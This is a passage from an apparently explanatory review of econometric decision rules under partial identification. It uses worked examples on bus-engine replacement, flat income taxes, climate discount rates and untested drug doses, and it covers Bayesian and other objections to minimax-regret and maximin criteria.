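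A planner with four options doesn't need such a wide set. Lower bounds set 1.96 standard errors below each estimate will all hold at once in at least 90 percent of samples, since each of the four fails in only 2.5 percent. Type 2's bound would be about 0.50 years and Type 1's about 0.33. Type 2 would therefore rank above Type 1 under Chernozhukov and colleagues' rule, which picks the policy with the highest simultaneous lower bound.

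These figures are approximate because the real predictions are not linear, but Woutersen and Ham's own results support the calculation. They applied the method to a model of single mothers' employment with more than a hundred parameters. For simple, smooth predictions, their 95 percent intervals were 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as those from the delta method, apart from one ratio that appears to be a misprint. The extremes of several thousand draws would give intervals of about this length. Intervals that reached the edges of the full set would have been more than five times as long as the delta-method intervals if the predictions were close to linear. Woutersen and Ham's proof requires the number of draws to grow without limit, and it also adds a small margin around each prediction, which the subsidy study leaves out.

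For a roughly linear prediction, an interval that reaches $4\,\sigma$ contains the truth far more than 90 percent of the time, so the published range is probably too wide. A strongly curved prediction is more worrying because its extremes may lie in a small corner of the set that no draw reaches, which would make the range too narrow without any sign of it.

Woutersen and Ham recommend a weighted version of the method. The analyst finds the combination of parameters that best tracks the prediction, for example by regressing the predictions on the draws. She then keeps only draws that put this combination close to its estimate, and applies a looser limit to all the parameters together. For the smooth predictions, the weighted intervals were about 1.0 to 1.3 times as long as the delta method's. For the share of time the mothers would spend working, which the researchers had to simulate month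 by month, weighting made almost no difference. The subsidy's effect is also simulated, so the weighted version might not narrow its range much.

Eisenhauer and colleagues also describe sampling from the edge of the set instead of its interior. This would help little, since the points would still lie in random directions, and the extremes of 30,000 of them would be about $4.3\,\sigma$ out. They also cite Gregor Reich and Kenneth Judd, who use optimisation to search directly for the lowest and highest predictions compatible with a good fit. That would remove the dependence on the number of draws, but for four types it requires eight searches, each of which solves the model many times.

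### When to replace a bus engine

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, chose a problem small enough that they could test decision rules before seeing any data, as Wald intended. It comes from a 1987 article by John Rust about Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet. Every month, he decided whether to give each bus routine maintenance or a new engine. Routine maintenance costs more as an engine's mileage rises. Replacement has a fixed cost and returns the mileage to zero.

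The manager doesn't know how far the buses will travel. Blesch and Eisenhauer used 4,292 monthly readings from 37 buses. They sorted a bus's monthly travel into three bands, so the unknown state is three probabilities that add up to one. They divided total mileage into 78 levels, which leaves an average of about 55 readings per level.

Their robust rule plans for the worst probabilities in a confidence set at each mileage level. The set contains all the probabilities that a statistical test at confidence level $\omega$ doesn't reject. When $\omega$ is 0, the rule uses the point estimate, and when $\omega$ is 1, it plans for the worst possible probabilities.

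The confidence level clearly affects decisions. For a bus with 75,000 miles, the manager chooses maintenance over replacement 25 percent of the time when acting on the point estimate, 33 percent at $\omega = 0.5$ and 43 percent at $\omega = 0.95$. If the true probabilities were the worst in the 95 percent set, the rule based on the point estimate would perform about 14 percent worse than the manager expected. But the rule based on the 95 percent set did better than that rule only when the true probabilities were at least as bad as the worst in the 50 percent set.

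Blesch and Eisenhauer then compared the rules over the whole range of possible probabilities, using a grid of 36 combinations in steps of 0.1. For each combination, they simulated 100 samples of 55 readings, derived a rule from each sample at each of eleven levels of $\omega$, and averaged the results. The best level was 0.36 for maximin and 0.1 for minimax regret. The point estimate did best when performance was averaged over the grid with equal weights.

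Even under the most cautious criterion, the chosen level was therefore far below 95 percent. Planning for the worst case in a large set protects the manager in a few unfavourable states but costs money in many others. This supports Manski's view that researchers should choose a coverage level for its effect on decisions. It is also consistent with the trial of ten drivers, where 80 percent sets led to less regret than 95 percent sets.

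Blesch and Eisenhauer introduced the method with a simpler problem, in which someone draws 50 balls from an urn and guesses the share that are black. They considered guesses that are a weighted average of the sample share and one half, and found that a weight of about 0.87 on the sample share gave the best worst-case result. This is close to the weight from Hodges and Lehmann's 1950 formula, $\sqrt{50}/(\sqrt{50}+1) \approx 0.88$.

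The bus results depend on several modeling choices. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs of maintenance and replacement above Rust's estimates, because at those estimates uncertainty about mileage hardly affects the decisions. They also treated the costs as known. To keep the calculation manageable, they let the worst-case probabilities in their robust rules differ from one mileage level to another, although a single set of probabilities generated the simulated data. This makes the rules more pessimistic than the problem requires and may partly explain why low confidence levels did best.

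A planner choosing a tuition subsidy therefore can't borrow the figure of 0.36. Nobody has tested how a 90 percent set, or any other, would perform in the Keane and Wolpin model over repeated surveys. Eisenhauer and colleagues are working on a fast approximation to the model so that they can estimate it many times. An analyst could use it to simulate surveys at a few dozen plausible parameter combinations, apply the rule at several confidence levels, and count how often it subsidises the wrong type and how many years of schooling are lost as a result.

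## Other applications: income tax, climate, drug dosage and relaxed structural models

The tuition study allowed for sampling error in 88 parameters but kept the form of Keane and Wolpin's model fixed. In work on income tax, climate policy, drug doses and bus engines, economists have mostly set sampling error aside and instead dropped assumptions they cannot check against data.

### A flat income tax

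A government that replaced a progressive income tax with a flat one might collect more money or less, depending on how much people would work under a tax they have never faced. Economic theory doesn't settle how much they would work, because someone who keeps less of each dollar may work less because work pays less, or work more to protect their income.

Most empirical studies conclude that higher taxes reduce work, and the CBO has accepted this in its forecasts. In *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, Manski (2014) suspects that the studies agree because of their models, which usually assume that hours move in only one direction as pay rises and that everyone in a broad group responds alike. He notes that in the 1920s the economists Pigou and Knight held that higher taxes make people work more.

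Manski begins by assuming only that people want more income and more leisure. Suppose the current tax takes 15 percent of income up to $50,000 and 25 percent of anything above that, and the proposed tax takes 20 percent of everything. Both take $20,000 from someone who earns $100,000. The flat tax takes more from people who earn less than $100,000, and less from people who earn more.

Suppose a lawyer who could earn $150,000 working full time works four days out of five. Under the current tax, she could have worked less than two thirds of the time, for under $100,000, but chose not to. The flat tax would make those shorter hours pay worse and her present hours pay better, so she won't switch to them. She might still work more than she does now, or cut back as far as two thirds. We can't infer anything about how a colleague on the same salary who works half time, or anyone whose full-time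 pay is below $100,000, would respond.

To test how much an analyst can learn from such reasoning, Manski simulated a population whose preferences he chose. Full-time pay ranged from $50,000 to $400,000, with 70 percent of people at the lowest level, and people could work full time, three quarters, half or not at all. The current tax was 20 percent on income up to $100,000 and 30 percent above that, and the flat tax was 25 percent. The current tax raised $7,652 per person, and the flat tax would have raised $9,211. An analyst who saw only wages, hours and current taxes could have predicted the following ranges.

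| What the analyst assumes | Revenue per person from the flat tax |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and knows only wages | $0–18,969 |
| People want more income and leisure | $593–18,969 |
| Also, people within each of two wage groups have the same mix of preferences | $3,744–14,149 |
| Also, everyone's preferences follow a standard formula | $6,883–10,444 |

The formula in the last row is the "constant elasticity of substitution" form. It describes each person with two numbers, which measure how much they value income relative to leisure and how readily they trade between the two. Many empirical studies assume far more. When Manski added the assumption that everyone in a wage group trades income for leisure equally readily, no mix of preferences could explain the choices of people with wages above $200,000. The assumption was false, since he had built five different degrees of readiness into the population.

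Even the narrowest range starts below $7,652, so the government could not be sure that the flat tax would raise more than the current one. Manski recommends no tax policy, and concludes that economists don't know enough about preferences to rank taxes credibly. The revenue range also understates the uncertainty, because two populations could make the same choices and pay identical taxes but differ in how much they gain from those choices. In the simulation, 21,311 possible preferences produced only 108 patterns of choice in the lower wage group and 99 in the higher one.

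The main weakness is that the ranges come from an invented population of people who each make a single decision about working hours. Real people also choose careers and training over many years. Manski concedes that the model is too simple for practical use, but he expects richer models to make prediction harder. He thinks only better data will help, such as observations of the same people under several tax schedules, or survey answers about how much people would work under taxes they haven't faced.

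### Rival climate models and discount rates

Economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy, to compare climate policies. They usually look for the path of emission cuts that minimizes the total cost over time of the cuts and the damage from warming. To do this, a planner must choose a climate model and a discount rate, the annual rate at which future costs count for less than present ones.

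In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio treat the disagreement between climate models as a case of partial identification, because more data in the statistical sense would not reveal which model is right. They propose minimising maximum regret across the models, so the planner does not have to weight them.

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, treated the discount rate as another unknown. They measured regret as extra total cost, and their analysis pointed to a relatively low discount rate of 2 percent. The minimax-regret policy kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–10 level for most of the weights they tried on costs and damages.

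A simplified example suggests why the rate comes out low. Suppose a planner knows that a given amount of emissions will do a million dollars of damage in a hundred years, but thinks the right discount rate could be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent. If the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the amount cut, the best cut is proportional to the present value of the damage, and regret grows with the square of the planner's error. As in the bus survey, the planner therefore minimises maximum regret by acting on the midpoint, in this case of the possible present values.

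| Discount rate | Present value of the damage |
|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 |
| 1.7% | $189,000 (midpoint) |
| 3% | $52,000 |
| 5% | $7,600 |

The midpoint corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 percent, well below the middle of the range of rates. A planner who used 3 percent as a single best guess would cut emissions about a quarter as much.

This example also shows that the method is vulnerable to the choice of the lowest rate on the list, which largely determines the policy. Raising the lowest rate from 1 to 2 percent lowers the midpoint to $73,000, so the planner would cut emissions by about 60 percent less. Raising the highest rate from 5 to 7 percent hardly affects the midpoint.

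The study's range of discount rates is meant to cover ethical disagreement as well as uncertainty about facts. Elsewhere, Manski wants society to decide what counts as welfare and researchers to determine which states are possible. How much to care about people born in 2126 seems to be a question for society, and there may be no true rate that a planner could regret missing. Minimising regret over such a range is perhaps better described as a compromise between people with different values.

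### A dose that nobody tested

Companies seeking US approval for a new cancer drug usually test one dose in the large final trial, often the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest with acceptable side effects. Manski (2023), in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, cites modelling work that suggests doctors could halve the doses of some immunotherapies, which stimulate the immune system to attack tumours, without making them less effective.

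The standard analysis of a trial treats each dose as a separate treatment, so it provides no information about a dose that nobody received. Researchers can estimate that dose's effects by fitting a curve, but they have to assume the curve's shape. Manski assumes only that if a dose would prevent the disease or cause a side effect in a patient, a higher dose would do the same.

In Manski's invented example, a patient can take no drug, a half dose or a full dose, and a trial has tested all but the half dose. Without the drug, 75 percent of patients have the disease and none has side effects. On the full dose, 25 percent have the disease and 67 percent have side effects. Welfare is 1 for a patient who has neither, and it falls by 0.75 with the disease and by 0.25 with side effects. Average welfare is therefore 0.44 without the drug and 0.65 on the full dose.

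At best, the half dose works as well as the full dose and causes no side effects. At worst, it does nothing against the disease and causes every side effect that the full dose does. Its average welfare therefore lies between

$$1 - 0.75(0.75) - 0.25(0.67) = 0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.75(0.25) - 0.25(0) = 0.81.$$

Manski worked out the choices that minimise maximum regret for a doctor with one patient and for a health authority that can divide a population between doses. He did this for five sets of treatment costs, measured in the same units as welfare.

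| Cost of half dose | Cost of full dose | Better of the two tested doses | Doctor's choice | Authority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Full | Full | 31% half, 69% full |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Full | Full | 40% half, 60% full |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Full | Full | 49% half, 51% full |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | None | None | 59% none, 41% half |
| 0 | 0.30 | None | Half | 31% none, 69% half |

The doctor chooses the untested half dose only in the last row. The midpoint of its range, 0.54, is the average of the results for the two tested doses. When cost is proportional to dose, the half dose's cost is also the average of the other two costs, so its midpoint net of cost can never exceed the net result of the better tested dose. The doctor would choose the half dose only if it cost less than that average.

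Manski also set the true welfare of the half dose in this population at 0.54. The doctor therefore chooses the best dose in every row, while a doctor who considered only the tested doses would choose wrongly in the last row. The authority does slightly worse than it could have. When the drug is free, giving 31 percent of patients the half dose lowers average welfare by 0.03 compared with giving everyone the full dose, but it reduces the authority's largest possible loss from 0.17 to 0.12.

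The example leaves out sampling error. Manski suggests an as-if decision based on the trial's results and leaves Wald's full problem to future research. He also treats the disease and side effects as either present or absent, and the choice of dose as a one-time decision, although doctors often adjust doses as they see how a patient responds. The assumption that higher doses always work at least as well is credible for many drugs, but it could fail if side effects led patients to stop taking a drug.

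### Bus engines without the convenient distribution

Researchers usually assume that the unobserved influences in a structural model, such as a traveller's personal preferences, follow a particular distribution. They often use the Gumbel distribution because it gives simple formulas for choice probabilities. They rarely have a theoretical reason to prefer it, and in many models no amount of data could identify the true distribution.

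Christensen and Connault (2021), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, keep the rest of the model and relax this assumption. Let $F^*$ be the distribution the researcher assumed and $F$ any other. In simplified notation, they find the lowest prediction by solving

$$\min_{\theta,\,F}\; E_F[k(U,\theta)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_F[g(U,\theta)] = P \;\text{ and }\; D(F\,\|\,F^*) \le \delta,$$

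and the highest by maximising instead. Here $U$ stands for the unobserved influences, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $k$ for the quantity to predict. The first condition requires the model to reproduce the observed choices $P$. The second keeps $F$ within a distance $\delta$ of the assumed distribution, an idea they borrowed from Hansen and Sargent's robust control. When $\delta$ is 0, the result is the usual point estimate. As $\delta$ grows, the range approaches the identified set for a researcher who assumes almost nothing about the distribution.

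A distribution can differ from $F^*$ in infinitely many ways, but Christensen and Connault showed that, for given values of $\theta$, a computer can replace the search over every possible distribution with a well-behaved optimisation over a fixed number of unknowns. Similar formulas then recover the distribution that produces each extreme, so researchers can judge whether it is plausible.

They applied the method to Rust's model of Harold Zurcher's bus engines and predicted the gain in average welfare from a subsidy that cut maintenance costs by 10 percent. The gains below are in the model's own units.

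| Distance allowed, $\delta$ | Range for the gain | Maintenance cost at the two ends | Engine cost at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | about 73 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 44.6–105.4 | 1.4 and 3.3 | 7.3 and 13.4 |
| 1 | near 0–160.5 | 0.1 and 5.0 | 3.2 and 17.2 |

At a distance of 0.01, a graph of the distribution looks almost identical to the Gumbel case, yet the predicted gain can be about 40 percent lower or higher. This is because a manager with low maintenance and engine costs may replace engines at the same mileage as one with high costs for both, if the unobserved influences differ slightly. An analyst can't tell the two apart from the records, but a 10 percent subsidy is worth much more to the manager with high costs.

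Christensen and Connault's 95 percent confidence sets for the bounds at 0.01 equaled the estimated bounds after rounding, though the sets treated the monthly mileage probabilities as known. Sampling error therefore mattered far less in this application than a distribution researchers had assumed for convenience.

Christensen and Connault's second application re-examines a study of American women born between 1941 and 1968. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss had estimated how much more women with a college degree gained from marriage than women with only some college education, and found that this premium rose from negative to positive across the generations. At a distance of 0.01, the range for the premium included both negative and positive values in every birth year. Christensen and Connault then required the unobserved tastes for different kinds of spouse to follow a more symmetrical pattern,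 which shrank the ranges by about two thirds and supported a rise over time. *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"* (2023) confirms this for small departures from the Gumbel distribution.

The hardest part of using this method is choosing $\delta$, which has no natural unit. Christensen and Connault suggest looking at how far the extreme parameter values would shift the model's predicted choices under the original distribution. For the bus engines, the shift was at most 1.4 percentage points at $\delta = 0.01$, but at $\delta = 10$ it reached 46 points for the upper end of the range. That helps, but a planner still has to decide how large a shift to allow. The ranges also assume the rest of the model is correct, including that maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage. Christensen and Connault report the ranges but do not choose a policy.

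### Whether the set changed the choice

Calculations from these figures show what a planner would choose in each case. For the income tax, suppose the planner cares only about revenue and uses the narrowest range. For the buses, suppose the subsidy has a known cost of 60 in the model's units and the planner uses the range at a distance of 0.01.

| Decision | Single estimate | Minimax regret | Maximin |
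|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax, judged by revenue | Adopt | Adopt | Keep the current tax |
| Emission cuts in the simplified example | As if the discount rate were 3% | As if it were 1.7% | As if it were 1% |
| Free drug, one patient | Full dose | Full dose | Full dose |
| Free drug, a population | Full dose for all | Half dose for 31% | Full dose for all |
| Maintenance subsidy | Adopt | Adopt | Refuse |

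The flat tax could lower revenue by $769 a person or raise it by $2,792, so a planner who minimises maximum regret adopts it, and would still do so with the widest range based on observed hours, $593 to $18,969. This does not show whether the tax would be a good policy, since it would take more from everyone who earns less than $200,000.

A planner who minimises maximum regret picks whichever of two options has the higher midpoint. When one option has a known result, using the set instead of the point estimate changes the choice only if the other option's midpoint and point estimate fall on opposite sides of that result. For the bus subsidy, the midpoint is 75 and the point estimate about 73, so the two methods lead to different choices only if the subsidy costs between 73 and 75. For the drug, a doctor who assumed that the half dose's results lay halfway between those of the tested doses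 would make the same choice as Manski's doctor in all five rows.

Climate policy is different because discounting makes the range lopsided. At most of the discount rates on the planner's list, distant damage hardly matters, but at a few low ones it matters a great deal, and the midpoint lies much closer to the present values for the low rates. In the drug example, the set instead affects the authority's choice because the authority can divide its patients.

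In the tax, climate and bus examples, a maximin planner's choice differs more often from the choice based on the point estimate. But that planner would never give a patient the half dose if it might be worse than the better of the two tested doses.

The set can also show how much further research could be worth. In the drug example with no costs, the doctor prescribes the full dose either way, but the half dose might be better by as much as 0.17 per patient, about a quarter of the welfare that the full dose provides. A company or health service could compare that figure with the cost of adding a third group of patients to the trial.

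## Objections to worst-case rules, and the Bayesian alternative

In the climate example, the lowest discount rate on the list largely determined the policy, whether or not anyone thought that rate likely. Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as data arrive, regard this as a basic fault of worst-case rules. They think the planner should weight each state by its probability and choose the policy with the highest expected welfare.

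### An unlikely state that decides the policy

Suppose the city's planner is fairly sure that few drivers would switch to public transport. An adviser then raises a fourth possibility, that free travel would revive the whole city centre and be worth 30 million dollars a week. The planner puts the chance of this at one in a thousand but can't rule it out.

| Policy | Few switch (79.9%) | Half switch (10%) | Most switch (10%) | Centre revives (0.1%) | Largest regret | Expected welfare |
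|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Halve the fare | −3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | −1.5 |
| Make travel free | −6 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 6 | −3.3 |

A planner who minimises maximum regret would have halved the fare before the adviser spoke. Once the new state is included, the same planner makes travel free, which has the lowest expected welfare of the three policies and would probably lose 6 million a week. A Bayesian planner would keep the current fare in both cases.

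Maximin has the opposite problem. It can leave the planner unable to learn from data. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that under this criterion "no amount of relevant experimentation" might change what someone does. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of treatment problems a maximin planner loses nothing by ignoring all the data. Savage thought minimax regret was less pessimistic, according to lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics. But in 1954 he published axioms about consistent choice which imply that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected welfare under some set of probabilities. Many Bayesians take this as proof that a rational planner must have such probabilities.

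Manski replies that planners often have no credible probabilities. Wald studied worst-case rules for the same reason, and thought them reasonable when a prior, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing data, "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Manski points to a 1994 debate about Bayesian analysis of medical trials, in which statisticians disagreed widely about how to choose a prior. Some Bayesians recommend a default prior for such cases, but they have not agreed on one, and the choice affects decisions.

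The trial with ten bus passes shows how much a prior can matter in a small sample. A Bayesian planner who starts with equal probabilities for "few", "half" and "most" makes travel free when at least four drivers switch, the same threshold that minimises maximum regret. A planner who starts with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent keeps the fare after four switchers, halves it after five and makes travel free only after six. With a hundred drivers, the two planners would nearly always agree.

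Manski does not reject probabilities as such. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski 2008), he mentions the considerable effort he has put into measuring people's subjective probabilities in surveys, and calls expected welfare an acceptable criterion with no special status. This is a good reply to the demand that every planner have a prior, but a weaker one in the fare example, where the planner knows that the fourth state is remote and a worst-case rule does not use that knowledge. Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership are one remedy. If the planner gives the fourth state a membership of 0.1 and the others full membership, the choice returns to halving the fare.

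### When no data can correct the prior

The case against relying on one prior is stronger when the data only partly identify the answer. Suppose two criminologists study the Utah records, and both expect that half of the confined boys would have stayed out of trouble at home. Confining nobody then has an expected success rate of 42 percent. Confining everybody does better only if more than about 44 percent of the boys who were not confined would have succeeded in confinement. If one criminologist expects 40 percent and the other 50 percent, the first will recommend confining nobody and the second will recommend confining everybody.

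In an ordinary problem, more data would bring them together, but more court records can't do that here because they don't show how unconfined boys would have fared in confinement. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, give this as the main reason to avoid a single prior in such problems. The data never update beliefs about the part they can't identify, so the decision depends on those beliefs however large the sample.

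A Bayesian could answer that minimax regret has a hidden prior. If all the boys must be treated alike, a planner who minimises maximum regret confines everyone, as does a Bayesian who expects a success rate of one half wherever the records are blank. But if the boys can be divided between policies, the minimax-regret planner confines 55 percent, while the Bayesian still confines everyone because any difference in expected welfare favours one policy for all.

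### Using a set of priors

A planner can also work with several priors at once. Statisticians call this approach robust Bayes, or Gamma-minimax, where Gamma is the set of priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces it to Herbert Robbins in 1951 and places it between the Bayesian and worst-case approaches. The planner is an ordinary Bayesian if the set contains one prior, and plans for the worst case over all states if it contains every possible prior.

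Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed a set that suits partial identification. The planner adopts a single prior for whatever the data can reveal, and considers every prior over what the data leave open. Christensen and colleagues do much the same. If $P$ stands for the quantities the data can estimate and $\Theta(P)$ for the identified set they imply, the planner solves

$$\min_{c \in C} \int \max_{\theta \in \Theta(P)} \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,\theta) - w(c,\theta)\Big]\, d\pi(P \mid \psi),$$

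where $\pi(P \mid \psi)$ describes the remaining uncertainty about $P$ after sample $\psi$. So the planner takes the worst case over the identified set and averages over sampling error. An analyst who dislikes priors altogether can draw values of $P$ by resampling the data instead.

Averaging can change the choice without changing the estimates. Suppose a country is considering a training programme that two others have tested. The estimated gain is −0.1 in country A and 3 in country B, each with a standard error of 1. The planner believes the gain at home differs from A's by at most 2 and from B's by at most 5.

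| | Lowest possible gain | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| From A's estimate | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| From B's estimate | −2.0 | 8.0 |
| Both together | −2.0 | 1.9 |

A planner who treats the estimates as correct finds a maximum regret of 2.0 for adopting the programme and 1.9 for refusing it, and so refuses. Averaging over the likely true values gives 1.5 for adopting and 1.9 for refusing, so the planner adopts. Averaging lowers the maximum regret from adopting because the lower limit is the higher of two uncertain numbers. It rises if either true value is well above its estimate, but falls far only if both are below. The upper limit depends almost entirely on A, so its errors cancel out in the average.

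Christensen and colleagues apply the method to 14 randomised trials of job training to ask whether Germany should have offered such a programme to young men and young women in 2010. For some groups, the recommendation differs from the one based on point estimates. They also prove that, in large samples, any rule that behaves differently from this averaging does worse by their own criterion. Unlike Manski's, that criterion averages over the quantities the data can estimate, so a planner who follows it has no guarantee that holds at every possible value of those quantities.

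Robust Bayes planners must still decide whether to judge plans by worst-case welfare or worst-case regret. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) warns that rules based on loss are sensitive to a term that is constant across plans. For example, suppose plan X yields 3 in one state and 0 in the other, while plan Y yields 1 in both. Maximin picks Y. If a recession abroad takes 10 from both plans in the first state, maximin switches to X, although neither plan affects the recession. The 10 cancels out when calculating regret, so a planner who minimises maximum regret picks X in both cases.

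With one prior, a planner who picks the best rule before seeing the data ends up making the same choice as one who waits for the data. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* that with several priors, the two approaches generally lead to different choices. They also find that the best choice may be to use a lottery or treat only part of the population, even when the planner waits for the data.

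Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, explains what can go wrong when a planner applies a worst-case rule after seeing the data. A trial abroad will indicate, with 90 percent reliability, whether a policy does harm or good there, and the planner thinks each equally likely. The planner believes the policy's average effect at home would be $-t$ if it does harm abroad and $t$ if it does good there, where $t$ is between 1 and 3. Before the trial, approving the policy regardless of the result has an expected value of zero for every $t$. After a bad result, the expected value is $-0.8t$, which is lowest at $t = 3$, where it is −2.4. After a good result, it is $0.8t$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where it is 0.8. These two worst values average −0.8, compared with zero before the trial.

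In effect, the planner believes that $t$ is 3 after one result and 1 after the other, which no prior in the original set allows. Lim concludes that planners should take the worst case after seeing the data only when their set of priors has a particular structure. The set that Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed has this structure.

### An extra option that reverses the ranking

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that the minimax-regret ranking of two options can change when a planner adds a third, as it did in the earlier example of three transport plans. Suppose a city doesn't know whether it will grow north or south.

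| Plan | Growth in the north | Growth in the south | Largest regret, buses and trains only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Cheaper trains | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New tram | −2 | 8 | – | 8 |

If the city can choose only between free buses and cheaper trains, free buses minimise maximum regret. If an engineer then proposes the tram, the city switches to cheaper trains, even though it does not build the tram and nothing about the buses or trains has changed. Chernoff thought that adding an option that would not be chosen should not affect the choice among the rest, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayesians obey it, preferring free buses to cheaper trains whenever the probability of growth in the north is above 3 in 7, with or without the tram. A maximin planner prefers cheaper trains in both cases.

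Manski answers this in the 2008 paper, a version of which he published as *Actualist rationality* (2011). He notes that Chernoff gave no argument for his intuition. He argues that a planner who wants the best result from the options actually on offer has no reason to care whether the choice would match one made from a list that nobody has offered, a principle he calls respect for actuality. A loss of welfare would matter, but he argues that violating Chernoff's principle does not lead the planner to a dominated policy. When only one policy minimises maximum regret, no other policy dominates it.

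He applies the same test to transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers corn to soy and soy to fallow land should prefer corn to fallow land. Suppose a farmer has three identical fields and can choose between corn and soy in the first, soy and fallow in the second, and corn and fallow in the third. Corn earns 2 in one kind of year and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. A farmer who plants corn in the first field and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow breaks transitivity, but earns 1 in either kind of year. Planting corn in the third field instead would earn 3 or 0, depending on the year. Both plans are reasonable, and the first breaks transitivity because it is diversified.

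Manski concludes that only dominance deserves universal acceptance, and he declines to tell a planner which criterion to use for choosing among undominated options. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that no decision rule dominates another in the class of partially identified problems they study, so dominance cannot narrow the planner's choice there.

His defence also takes the list of options as given, but in a city hall somebody draws it up, and an official who preferred the trains could get them by adding the tram. Only some additions can have this effect, because an option that is not the best in any state leaves the regrets of the others unchanged. Lim and Park include a version of this property among the axioms that characterise minimax regret. The tram would be the best plan if the city grew to the south, so by considering it the city learns that free buses could fall further short of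 the best plan than it had thought, and a planner might reasonably respond to that.

### A rule that looks wrong once the data are in

In Stoye's trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recovered on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one, yet the rule that minimises maximum regret keeps the old treatment. The rule gives each treatment one point for every patient who recovered on it and one for every patient who did not recover on the other. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 points and the old one gets 550 + 1 = 551.

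When a coin toss assigns each patient, this is a sensible way to count. If the new treatment's recovery rate is higher by $d$, each patient votes for it with probability $(1+d)/2$, so the chance of choosing wrongly depends only on $d$. For 1,100 patients the results are:

| True difference in recovery rates | Chance of choosing the worse treatment | Expected loss in the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
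| 0.5 points | 43% | 0.2 points |
| 2.3 points | 22% | 0.5 points |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.2 points |
| 10 points | 0.04% | 0.004 points |

The expected loss never exceeds about half a percentage point, which is the guarantee that Wald's approach provides.

Lim and Park explain the odd advice by asking what beliefs would justify it. A minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for a Bayesian with a certain prior, called least favourable because it puts all its weight on the states where the rule does worst. Stoye had discussed one such prior, and Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem is based on the same size of difference, about 0.023 with 1,100 patients.

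Keeping the old treatment therefore makes sense only to someone who is certain that the recovery rates differ by 2.3 points but doesn't know which is higher. This person might think that one treatment cures about 51 percent of patients and the other about 49. After the trial, they would believe there is about a 52 percent probability that the old treatment is better, and would attribute the observed 44-point gap to chance, although it is more than 20 standard errors wide.

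Coin tosses would almost never produce such a lopsided trial, but milder conflicts are more common. In Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule withheld a treatment that had passed a conventional test a non-negligible share of the time, especially when nearly everyone or hardly anyone recovered. In the Saudi data on job-matching services, the rule sometimes recommended giving men the information in subgroups where those who received it had signed up less often than those who did not.

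Another of their examples doesn't depend on an uneven split. A planner has two studies of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The effect at home may differ from the effect in the first study by up to 2, and from the effect in the second by up to 1. Here, a rule that minimises maximum regret ignores the first study and adopts the policy if the second estimate is zero or more. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, even though subtracting 1.96 standard errors and the maximum difference of 2 from the first estimate still leaves a gain of about 1.

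A planner who acts on a set estimate would use both studies. Together they give an interval from 1.04 to 2.91, so the planner adopts the policy.

### What deciding after the data costs

A decision procedure is dynamically consistent if the planner still wants to follow it after seeing the data. Lim and Park show that as-if decisions over a set pass this test, because a planner who anticipates deciding that way is solving

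$$\min_{c(\cdot)} \int \max_{s \in S(\psi)} \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c(\psi),s)\Big]\, d\mu(\psi),$$

where $\mu$ is the planner's belief about which samples are likely to occur. The term inside the integral depends only on the policy chosen after sample $\psi$. The planner can therefore make the whole integral as small as possible by choosing the best policy for each sample separately, and $\mu$ does not affect the choice. An economist who evaluates cash payments to poor families may have no prior over every way the families could respond, but may know from experience what results such studies usually produce.

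Consistency alone is a weak recommendation, because the set $S(\psi)$ can come from any procedure, including a bad one. If the set contained only "few" after every sample, the city would always keep the fare and never wish to change its mind.

The planner also loses Wald's guarantee, which limits expected loss whichever state is true, because the average here is taken over the planner's own beliefs about samples. For the two studies, the largest expected regret in any state is about 0.51 for the rule that uses the second study alone and about 0.63 for the as-if rule. With ten bus passes the gap was larger, at 1.97 million dollars a week against 0.86 million. In a trial with equal groups there is no gap, because the two rules always agree.

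Manski himself judges any decision rule by its average welfare across samples, and he has defended this standard against Bayesians. In his 1985 textbook, James Berger called it "bizarre" to average over data that never occurred when the planner could condition on the data in hand. Manski answers that a planner designing a trial has no data yet and so must consider every result it could produce. He adds that Berger's alternative needs a credible prior.

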